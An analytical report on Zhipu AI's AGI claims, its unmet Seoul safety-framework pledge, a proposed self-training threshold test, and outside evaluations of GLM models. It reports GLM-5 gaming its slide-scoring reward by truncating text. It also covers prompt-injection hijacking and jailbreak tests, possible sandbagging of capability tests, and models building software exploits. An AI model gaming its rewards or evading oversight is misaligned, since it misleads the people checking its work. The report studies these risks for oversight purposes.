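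Li (2 November 2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang regarded recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI. Tang argued that it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight.

The two statements may be compatible. Tang may be impatient with today's debates because he thinks they are mostly about chatbots giving offensive or dangerous answers, which he sees as a small matter compared with losing control of a system that redesigns itself. He could still take that larger danger seriously, which would also fit his interest in superalignment two years earlier.

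But the reconciliation fails because, if self-improvement is the path to AGI, its risks begin while models are still short of AGI. According to Tang, a small version of the self-improvement loop was already running in September. His demanding definition of AGI makes the problem worse, because even a very dangerous model can fall short of it. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can exploit well-hidden flaws in popular software, at times without human supervision. Mythos is not AGI by Tang's definition, but its ability to break into hospital systems is more than a low-level problem.

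The remark is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. If OhmyNews interpreted it correctly, Tang, the founder of a company that signed them, considers most of what they currently cover to be minor.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the pace of progress, and several American executives supported him. According to 联合早报's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "threat narratives" and said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem by themselves, while the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a Cold War script. The article doesn't include a reply from Zhipu. OhmyNews presents Tang's remark as the opposing view, but doesn't show that he meant it as an answer to Amodei.

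Zhipu had good reason not to endorse the proposal. Amodei wanted America and its allies to widen their lead over China as a condition of slowing down, partly by banning sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tang could have agreed that the technology was moving too fast but rejected those terms and proposed his own. Instead, one day after Amodei's essay, Zhipu announced how it would spend a new US$5 billion.

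### Which claims could turn out to be wrong?

A claim is more valuable if some event could prove it false. By this standard, the most valuable claims from Zhipu's leaders are the company's plans for its next models, and the least valuable are their statements about AGI.

| Claim | What would show it to be wrong | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2023: self-taught AI surpasses people in every respect within 5 to 20 years | No such AI by 2043 | Open |
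| Zhang Peng, September 2025: AI still falls far short in many areas in 2030 | AI matches people almost everywhere by 2030 | Open |
| Tang, January 2026: GLM-5 will appear soon | A long delay | Right: Zhipu released it on 12 February |
| Tang, January 2026: Zhipu will work on a new architecture this year | No new design | Right: GLM-5.4 uses the Loop Transformer |
| Tang, January 2026: Zhipu aims to lead internationally this year | Rivals abroad remain ahead | Not met by August, when American models led |
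| Tang, May 2026: a natively multimodal model within months | A flagship still built around text alone | Unclear |
| Tang, July 2026: no pursuit of short-term income from applications for two years | A turn toward such products before July 2028 | Too early to judge |

A "natively multimodal" model, as in the table, learns from images and sound as well as text from the start of its training. Tang's promise of one is a better claim than any of his statements about AGI because it had an approximate deadline and a visible result.

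Tang has a good record on products, but he makes it sound better than it is. In the January letter, he wrote that Zhipu had met its goal of releasing a "Top 1" model by the end of 2025. As evidence, he said that GLM-4.7 ranked first among open models and among Chinese models in several evaluations. That comparison leaves out the closed American models that were its strongest competition.

A good record on products is weak evidence about AGI, because Zhipu controls when it releases GLM-5 but not whether self-play produces new science. A useful claim about the self-training plan would include a specific result and a date. Tang has made no such claim. An example would be that by the end of 2027 a GLM model will train a successor that beats it on a fixed set of outside tests, without people choosing the exercises.

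### Money and motive

Zhipu has a strong interest in sounding ambitious. Two days before the July letter, it sold new shares for HK$31.375 billion (about US$4 billion), 字母榜 reports, and it was preparing a second listing in Shanghai. The letter was for staff, but newspapers had it the same day.

*智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that Zhipu's share price explains the letter. MiniMax had just lost much of its value after its early investors became free to sell. Investors had started to judge MiniMax by revenue, growth and customer retention, as they would an ordinary software company. Zhipu's value had dropped from HK$1 trillion to HK$730 billion. According to the commentary, Tang wanted investors to see Zhipu as an AGI company before they settled on seeing it as a coding company. It points out that he barely mentioned programming, the business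 that had lifted Zhipu's value until then.

This may well explain the timing and the omission. It explains the research plan less well, because Tang had included self-learning in his 2024 slides and continual learning in his January letter, when the share price was not yet a worry. Tang's later letter also could not have raised the price of the July shares, which Zhipu had already sold. Talk of AGI does not reliably support a share price, either. MiniMax's founder had promised the week before to take no salary until his company achieved AGI. On the Monday after Tang's later letter, MiniMax's shares fell another 17%, while Zhipu's closed almost flat, as Jiang reported.

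Zhipu's spending is the best evidence against the sceptics' view that its AGI claims are only a story for investors, since telling such a story would have cost far less. In the first half of 2026, the company spent about US$310 million on research and development. According to CNA, it plans to put about 60% of the net proceeds of the September fundraising, or nearly US$3 billion, into its next GLM models and what it calls its "fully self-training system". That would pay for almost five years of research at the rate of the first half of the year.

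The money shows that Zhipu intends to build more capable models. It is weaker evidence of an interest in AGI, because the 60% covers both the self-training system and the GLM models, which Zhipu sells, and the company gives no split between them. A developer with no interest in AGI would also need to spend heavily on its next model to keep its customers. The half-year accounts are no test of the July pledge either, because they end eleven days before Tang made it.

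Safety, the aim Tang most wanted to stress, is the only one of his four with no visible connection to the September money. OhmyNews lists the uses of that money as new GLM models, the self-training system and computing infrastructure. Zhipu may well pay for safety research from one of these budgets or from its ordinary income.

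## What did Zhipu promise in Seoul?

In Seoul, Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below thresholds set in advance. Zhipu and 15 other companies signed the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody is responsible for checking whether Zhipu keeps them.

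The full text is short, with an opening statement, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy from September 2024 titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The promise, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph I requires signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They must also assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that an early check isn't needed. The assessment has to cover how well the company's safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. If the model's weights are open, foreseeable misuse includes retraining a copy to remove its refusals, which a company would miss if it tested only the model as released.

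Under paragraph II, the company must set risk thresholds, explain its choice of thresholds, check how close its models are to them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. According to a note on the definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A threshold such as "Our models must not harm society" would therefore be too vague, because no test could settle whether a model had breached it.

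Under Paragraph III, the company must explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing how a model behaves or protecting "unreleased model weights" from theft. The commitments do not forbid open weights.

Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below that threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

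This promise to stop depends on paragraph II. If Zhipu never sets a threshold, the promise never takes effect. Zhipu also chooses the thresholds itself, so it could set them too high for any model it is likely to build. The main protection against this is that outsiders can read the thresholds and object.

Under paragraphs V and VI, the company must keep investing in better risk assessment and safeguards, assign responsibility for them, and provide enough resources. Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about all of this. Under paragraph VIII, the company must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks and checking whether it follows its framework, so it could comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

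The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, separate from the eight paragraphs. These include encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### What Zhipu had to publish

Much of what the signatories promised can happen in private. The table separates what they must make public from what they need only do.

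| Subject | Make public | Do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How the company assesses severe risks | Assess its frontier models, including before deployment |
| Thresholds | The thresholds, the reasons for them, and examples of intolerable risk | Monitor how close models are to a threshold |
| Safeguards | How it will choose and apply them | Apply them and keep improving them |
| Reaching a threshold | The process it will follow | Follow the process and, in the extreme, give up the model |
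| Outsiders | How they take part, if they do | Share further details privately with trusted bodies, as appropriate |
| Changes of approach | What has changed and why | |

The middle column mostly lists plans. The commitments do not clearly require a company to publish the results of its risk tests on a particular model. Paragraph VII could cover test results, since it calls for transparency about how a company carries out its other promises. But a company may withhold anything that "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

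Part of this exception is sensible. If a model gave good advice on making a pathogen, publishing the advice would help people who want to do harm. The commercial part is easier to abuse, because a developer could call almost any unflattering test result commercially sensitive. But it would be a poor excuse for publishing no framework at all, since the promise to publish one is in the opening statement, which has no such exception.

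A bigger loophole is the definition of "frontier AI". The commitments cover only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Zhipu could argue that its models trail the best American ones and therefore fall outside the commitments. There is no sign that it has argued this, and the argument would be hard to reconcile with Tang's claim in January 2026 to have caught up with the world's top models. This reading would also exempt most of the other signatories most of the time, which they presumably did not intend.

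### The deadline and who enforces it

The signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. That gave Zhipu almost nine months. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and Zhipu was not among them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

Missing the deadline carries no penalty. The commitments do not create an inspector or give any government the power to demand documents or stop a release. Paragraph I mentions evaluations by outside experts and governments, but a company only has to consider their results "as appropriate".

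At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers voluntarily agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

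That leaves public pressure. The UK government's press release announcing the signatories, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. It also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the pledge but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Public pressure is weakest on a company that publishes no framework, because outsiders have no thresholds to compare with its conduct.

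### Was Zhipu the only Chinese signatory?

Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory from 21 May 2024 to 7 February 2025. The other 15 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI.

On 7 February 2025, the UK government added four companies to the list. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. This brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese. If the original deadline also applied to these four, they had three days to meet it.

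The outdated claim that Zhipu is the only Chinese signatory is easy to repeat by mistake, because it appears in good sources that were correct when published. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made it on 28 January 2025, ten days before the list of signatories changed.

The later summits in Paris and New Delhi seem to have changed neither the list of organisations nor the text. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a log of updates. In June 2026, after both summits, the log showed only one change since publication, the addition of organisations on 7 February 2025.

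### What did China's government sign?

China's government signed neither of the two main statements that governments adopted in Seoul. On 21 May, national leaders issued the Seoul Declaration, a general statement supporting international cooperation on AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists its adopters as the European Union and ten countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

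The Seoul Ministerial Statement, which followed on 22 May, is closer to what Zhipu had signed. In it, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for advanced AI. They said such AI could pose severe risks if it could help people outside governments obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. China did not join, according to the law firm Freshfields.

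China's government, universities and leading companies sent representatives to the summit, and China took part in the ministers' discussions on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China had also signed the declaration at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Neither British press release explains why it did not sign in Seoul.

Under paragraph II, a company should set its thresholds with input from its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should fit the international agreements that government has joined. Zhipu's home government, China, did not join the new ministerial statement, so this rule does not require Zhipu's thresholds to fit it. The practical difference may be small, because the ministers also referred to the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons, and China is a party to both. Zhipu could therefore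 set a threshold for help with such weapons without going beyond what its government has already agreed to.

There is also no sign that Beijing objected to Zhipu's signature. The state-run newspaper China Daily reported without criticism that Zhipu and 15 foreign companies had agreed to develop AI safely (Yang, 2024, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*). This is some evidence that the government found the signature acceptable, but not that it had asked for it.

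### What Zhipu said about signing

Zhipu's only known statement on the signing is a short comment in English by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, in the press release of 21 May. He said that AGI could transform many parts of life and that it brought "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He called for robust measures to align AI systems with human values and ethical standards.

Zhang did not mention thresholds, the framework or the possibility of giving up a model. Some other signatories were more specific. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said his company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the summit in France.

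No Chinese statement by Zhipu about the signing has come to light. The company's first environmental, social and governance report, which its board approved in March 2026, would have been a natural place to mention it. In the pages on technology ethics, Zhipu (2026) describes an ethics committee that reviews its models and cites two sets of Chinese rules on AI, but not the Seoul commitments. Those pages also mention voluntary commitments on technology ethics without naming any.

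In a passage on "red lines" in the same report, Zhipu rejects using its technology to develop lethal autonomous weapons or surveillance that violates people's privacy. These red lines limit what people may do with a model, whereas a Seoul threshold could apply even if every customer behaved well, for instance if a model became able to copy itself onto other computers.

### Why did Zhipu sign?

Nobody at Zhipu has publicly explained why the company signed when other Chinese developers did not. Any account of its motives is therefore conjecture, though some fit the evidence better than others.

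Zhipu had a choice. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they considered the companies' support critical. He does not name the companies or say any refused, and he thinks absence did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Some may have needed more time, which would fit with MiniMax and 01.ai joining later.

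Zhipu's leaders may have signed partly out of conviction, but that probably wasn't their main reason. Zhang linked AGI with safety in his statement, and Tang Jie, the founder, listed superalignment among his research aims later that year. People who expect to build AI far more capable than humans would naturally worry about controlling it. But Zhang's statement was easy to make, and he could have made it without signing. If the leaders had signed mainly because they believed in the promise, they would probably have mentioned it more often afterwards. Tang, for instance, left it out of his July 2026 letter.

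Zhipu may also have wanted international standing. It was five years old and much smaller than most of the other signatories. Signing got it into headlines such as the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). The British government also had a reason to feature Zhipu, since a Chinese name made the agreement look global, and its press release mentions Zhipu before any other signatory. Gaining publicity doesn't prove that Zhipu signed to get it, but the publicity was easy to predict.

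Zhipu may also have hoped that the pledge would reassure foreign investors, customers or suppliers. The Saudi fund Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu the same month as the summit, where Saudi Arabia signed the ministerial statement. The timing suggests a connection, but there is no evidence that Prosperity7 asked for the pledge or cared about it. Zhipu may have hoped to keep its access to American technology too, but the United States restricted that access eight months later by putting the company on its Entity List.

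Zhipu most likely signed mainly for international standing. That explains why it has said so little about the pledge since, because most of the prestige came on the day of the announcement. Conviction may also have played a part, but the signature alone is weak evidence of it. Zhipu sacrificed little by signing in May 2024, when Tang himself described Chinese research as a generation behind GPT-4 and the company was unlikely to have to give up a model soon. Publishing a framework with real thresholds would have been much better evidence, because it would have taken some work, limited Zhipu's freedom somewhat, and brought far fewer headlines.

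## Did Zhipu publish the safety framework it promised?

No, Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline and still had no public safety framework at the end of that year. In a survey published in July 2026, it confirmed that it had not released one, and none is known to have appeared since. Some other signatories haven't published frameworks either, including the other two from China, MiniMax and 01.ai.

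### The record at three dates

The best evidence for the first two dates is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the frameworks that signatories have published. A version from shortly after the Paris summit lists Zhipu among the signatories that had not yet published one, and so does a later version from December 2025.

Zhipu, however, described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress" in survey answers released in July 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices. A table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave the same status in November. But in its December *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute told Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", which suggests that the full framework was not yet public.

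METR is almost certainly right. Zhipu named no document in its 2025 answer, although it wasn't asked to. In the next survey it chose a different answer, "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu may have published a framework and then withdrawn it, but there is no trace of one.

Zhipu may have been describing an internal document, since the survey had no option for a framework that a company uses but keeps private. In the same 2025 survey, Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which would make little sense if it had no threshold. But Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish its thresholds, so an internal one would not fulfill the pledge.

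The most direct evidence so far is Zhipu's 2026 survey answer, in an index that covers events up to 3 June. Web searches in English and Chinese found no framework from before or after that date. They could have missed a page on one of Zhipu's own sites or a passage in its listing prospectus, but Zhipu had every reason to mention such a text in its survey answer. Among its known publications, the closest to a framework is the technology ethics section of its first environmental, social and governance report, but that section sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

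In December 2024, Zhipu and other Chinese developers signed the AIIA commitments under China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The commitments call for companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", in the Future of Life Institute's translation. This is a second promise to set limits, and it doesn't replace the framework Zhipu promised in Seoul, because Zhipu would still have to say what its limits are.

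### How the other signatories did

Shortly after the Paris summit, METR listed ten of the original 16 signatories as having published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, though xAI had published only a draft. No other original signatory had joined them by December 2025.

| Signatories | Published soon after the Paris summit | Published by December 2025 |
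|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | 10 | 10 |
| The four that joined in February 2025 | 1 (Magic) | 2 (Magic and Nvidia) |
| All 20 | 11 | 12 |
| The three Chinese companies | 0 | 0 |

METR counted only eleven companies with published safety frameworks after the Paris summit in February 2025, so the claim on some wikis that twelve had published by December 2024 can't be right. The correct date is probably December 2025.

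Besides Zhipu, the original signatories without a framework were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

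All three Chinese signatories failed to publish a safety framework, but so did American, French and Emirati companies, so being Chinese does not fully explain Zhipu's failure. MiniMax and 01.ai had a better excuse than Zhipu in February 2025, because they had only just joined, but by December they had had ten months to publish.

Even among the companies that published a framework, some did not do all they had promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve documents, all but Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. Only eight of the original 16 signatories had published such thresholds, and only six had published conditions for halting a model's development.

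Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it, so a published framework is only a limited assurance. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a limit. Outsiders could see these changes because they had the earlier texts. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023, and anyone can compare them. If Zhipu has loosened an internal threshold since 2024, nobody outside the company would know.

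### What a threshold has to contain

A useful threshold connects a measurement to an action. Under the Future of Life Institute's version, a company must apply a particular control when a risk indicator crosses a set level. Without a measurement, the company can always say that its model is below the threshold. The rule also has to name the control, because otherwise the company could cross the threshold without having to do anything differently.

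OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which METR quotes at length, is a reasonable template. Under one of its thresholds, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This comparison matters because a model that only repeats what a student could already find with a search engine adds little danger.

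OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A higher level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one itself by controlling laboratory equipment. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The thresholds depend on accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, which an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves.

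OpenAI's rule still has gaps, which outsiders can identify only because the company published its framework. OpenAI decides for itself what counts as "sufficiently" reducing a risk. The Future of Life Institute adds that the framework doesn't clearly connect its thresholds to particular tests and that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

Most of Zhipu's models have open weights, so its framework would need a stricter limit for publishing weights than for selling access, a distinction OpenAI can mostly leave out. The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, allows thresholds to account for a model's safeguards and how a company deploys it. The same model could therefore be below a threshold on Zhipu's own servers and above it as a download.

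### A threshold for level 4

The five levels contain no such condition, since Zhipu does not have to do anything when a model reaches a level, and reaching level 4, self-learning, would be a success.

It could also be a trigger. To test whether a new GLM model can train itself, Zhipu could put it in a sandbox for two weeks with a copy of its own weights and a fixed amount of computing power. The model would write exercises and train the copy on them, without people choosing or marking anything. Meanwhile, Zhipu's researchers would train a second copy with the same computing power and time. An outside laboratory would then give the original model and both copies tasks that neither Zhipu nor the model had seen.

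The limit could be half the improvement that the researchers achieve. If the original model solves 40% of the tasks and the researchers' copy solves 50%, the model would reach the limit when the copy it trained solves 45%. Zhipu should run the test several times and count the best result, because the test is meant to show what the model can do. One half is only an example, and Zhipu would have to justify the figure it chose in a real framework. One argument for one half is that a company can run many such models at once, so even models that are fairly mediocre at training themselves could produce new versions faster than people can check them.

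A lower figure, such as 42%, could serve as a warning, after which Zhipu would have to repeat the test every month. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" for the same purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute.

If the model crossed the threshold, Zhipu would stop all self-training outside the test and would neither sell access to the model nor publish its weights. It could resume only after outside testers confirmed that staff could interrupt a training run and restore the previous version, and that the self-trained copy stayed below separate limits for cyberattacks and weapons. Publishing the weights would require more, because anyone who downloaded the model could run the same training loop without a sandbox. If the safeguards failed, Zhipu would give up the model.

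The framework would also have to name the person who makes these decisions, and that person should be able to stop a training run without the chief executive's approval. Even established frameworks are weak on this point. For example, the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives.

One weakness of the test is that Zhipu could make a model look less capable by giving it poor instructions or putting its best people on the rival team. The outside laboratory should therefore set up the whole test as well as mark the results. Zhipu would not be the only company with this problem, since only seven of the twelve policies that METR examined include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

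A threshold like this would probably not have stopped any model Zhipu has released. Even the small self-improvement loop Tang Jie described in September would not have reached it, because the loop still depended on people. The threshold would start to matter if the "fully self-training system" that Zhipu is now paying for works as intended.

### Does a company behind the frontier have anything to declare?

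Zhipu could defend itself by saying its models were behind the best American ones, so it had no severe risks to write about. It came close to this argument in the 2025 survey, when the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a plan for keeping AGI controllable. Zhipu said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI".

The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" narrowly, which gives the defence some support. But the signatories promised to publish a framework by a fixed date and did not make this conditional on having a frontier model by then. The commitments also refer to "pre-defined thresholds", which a company must set before its models reach them. If Zhipu waited until it had a frontier model, it would set the thresholds already knowing whether that model passed.

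The defence that Zhipu was too far behind to need a framework also became weaker with each major release. It was most plausible in February 2025, more than five months before GLM-4.5. GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, released in February and June 2026, were close to the leading American models on some programming tests. Those results do not prove that Zhipu's models were dangerous, or that they matched the best American ones in general.

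Cohere, Naver and G42 did not have the most advanced models either, but all three had published frameworks by the Paris summit or shortly after it. G42, from Abu Dhabi, included thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. A company with little risk to report can write a short framework in which it names its thresholds, explains why its current models are well below them, and says when it will test again.

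Zhipu could start from an existing template. METR offers one draft for "Pre-Frontier AI" and another for frontier developers, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR has put the second draft in the public domain, so Zhipu could copy it without asking. Adapting it would still take work, especially on tests and open weights, but a company with Zhipu's research budget could afford that.

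## What do Zhipu's model releases show about risk testing?

Zhipu has published tests of harmful and biased answers, but before August 2026 it reported almost nothing about severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That month it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking. Nearly everything the public knows about the dangers of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released two months earlier, comes from outside testers.

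### What Zhipu reported about each model

*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Zhipu's report on GLM-4, describes the company's safety work in some detail. It came out in June 2024, the month after the Seoul summit. According to the report, Zhipu removed blacklisted web pages and text with sensitive keywords from the training data. A red team kept asking the model questions that tend to draw out unsafe answers. People then improved the harmful answers, and Zhipu used the results for further training.

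The team measured the outcome with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, including mental health, illegal activities and bias. GLM-4 scored 87.2%, slightly below Claude 3 Opus (87.5%) and the best version of GPT-4 (89.7%). The team used only Chinese questions and left out the most sensitive ones, which some companies' services tend to block.

The version tested on SafetyBench ran on Zhipu's own servers, so Zhipu could still correct or withdraw it. In the same report, Zhipu announced GLM-4-9B but gave no SafetyBench score for this smaller model, whose open weights it could not take back once released.

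The report *GLM-4.5* (2025) again uses SafetyBench, a benchmark of 11,435 questions in Chinese and English. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. The model scored lowest, 77.4%, on unfairness and bias, which Zhipu said it was still working on.

SafetyBench is a poor guide to severe risks. Its multiple-choice questions can show whether a model recognises the safe option, for instance that someone who smells gas should open a window and not light a candle. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent would also get this right, and its score would not show whether it would give that explanation to a user who asked.

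Zhipu's next major report, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), dropped even this test. It covers dozens of benchmarks but contains no safety test, risk threshold or account of how Zhipu decided the model was safe to release. In 2024, harmlessness was one of the criteria Zhipu used to choose between its model's answers in training, but the corresponding part of the GLM-5 report lists correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks.

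One result in the report does concern a severe risk, though Zhipu presents it as a coding score. CyberGym tests how well an AI agent deals with real software vulnerabilities. GLM-5 succeeded on 43.2% of its 1,507 tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 23.5% for GLM-4.7 and 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhipu called the gain over GLM-4.7 a significant improvement, but a developer with a safety framework would also have had to explain what the gain meant for its cyber threshold.

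Zhipu also found that GLM-5 gamed its training on making slides. A program scored the layout, and the model learned to raise its score by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu fixed the scoring program, and the report describes the cheating only as an engineering problem. Bad slides are harmless, but the same kind of cheating could undermine Tang's plan for self-training models.

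Before announcing GLM-5, Zhipu released it anonymously as "Pony Alpha" on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A quarter of the users who guessed its origin thought it was a new Claude. Zhipu was pleased that people had judged the model without prejudice. But those users couldn't know which company was responsible for the model or whether that company had signed a safety pledge.

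GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June 2026. Its model card, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, cites the GLM-5 paper as the technical report, but that paper reports no safety tests. The card does name outside testers, but they tested the model's capabilities. The firms Proximal and Abundant AI ran programming benchmarks, and the makers of PostTrainBench ran their own benchmark, which, as its name suggests, is about training models.

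| Model | Safety or cyber tests reported by Zhipu | Type of risk | Outside testers named | Delay or limit on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 (2024) | SafetyBench, Chinese questions: 87.2%; internal red team | Harmful or biased answers | None | None known |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | SafetyBench: 89.9% | Harmful or biased answers | None for this test | None known |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | CyberGym, as a coding test: 43.2% | Cyberattack | Only for ability | None known |
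| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | None known | None | Only for ability | None known |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CyberGym and ExploitBench; tests with security partners | Cyberattack | Vetted security partners | Weights delayed by two weeks |
| GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Safety work under way at launch | Not specified | None known | Weights held back until the work is finished |

None of the tests in the table concerns biological weapons or loss of control.

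Zhipu's approach to risk testing first clearly changed with GLM-5.3. The company warned that the model was very capable of finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Zhipu thereby accepted the principle behind the Seoul commitments, that a model's abilities can be a reason to delay its release.

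### What outsiders found in GLM-5.2

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried out the most detailed public test of a GLM model. In July 2026 it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI first reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and well behind that of the strongest closed models.

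| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

For ExploitBench, CAISI tested each model on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards for these tests, so the figures for those models reflect more capability than a member of the public could access.

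CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But on ten ExploitBench tasks it never refused to build an attack. A criminal could therefore easily get help by leaving out the criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result does not show whether the model could help anyone make a weapon.

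GLM-5.2's best result was in resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none worked. Attacks that CAISI tailored to the model needed more attempts than those against other open-weight models, but fewer than those against closed American models.

Readers may suspect CAISI of bias because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on its Entity List. The favourable findings make bias less likely, as does their agreement with a British test from the same month. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, asked how old a closed model has to be before an open one matches it.

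AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 suit a technical person without much cyber knowledge, and the hardest eight call for ten or more years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so real targets would often be harder to attack.

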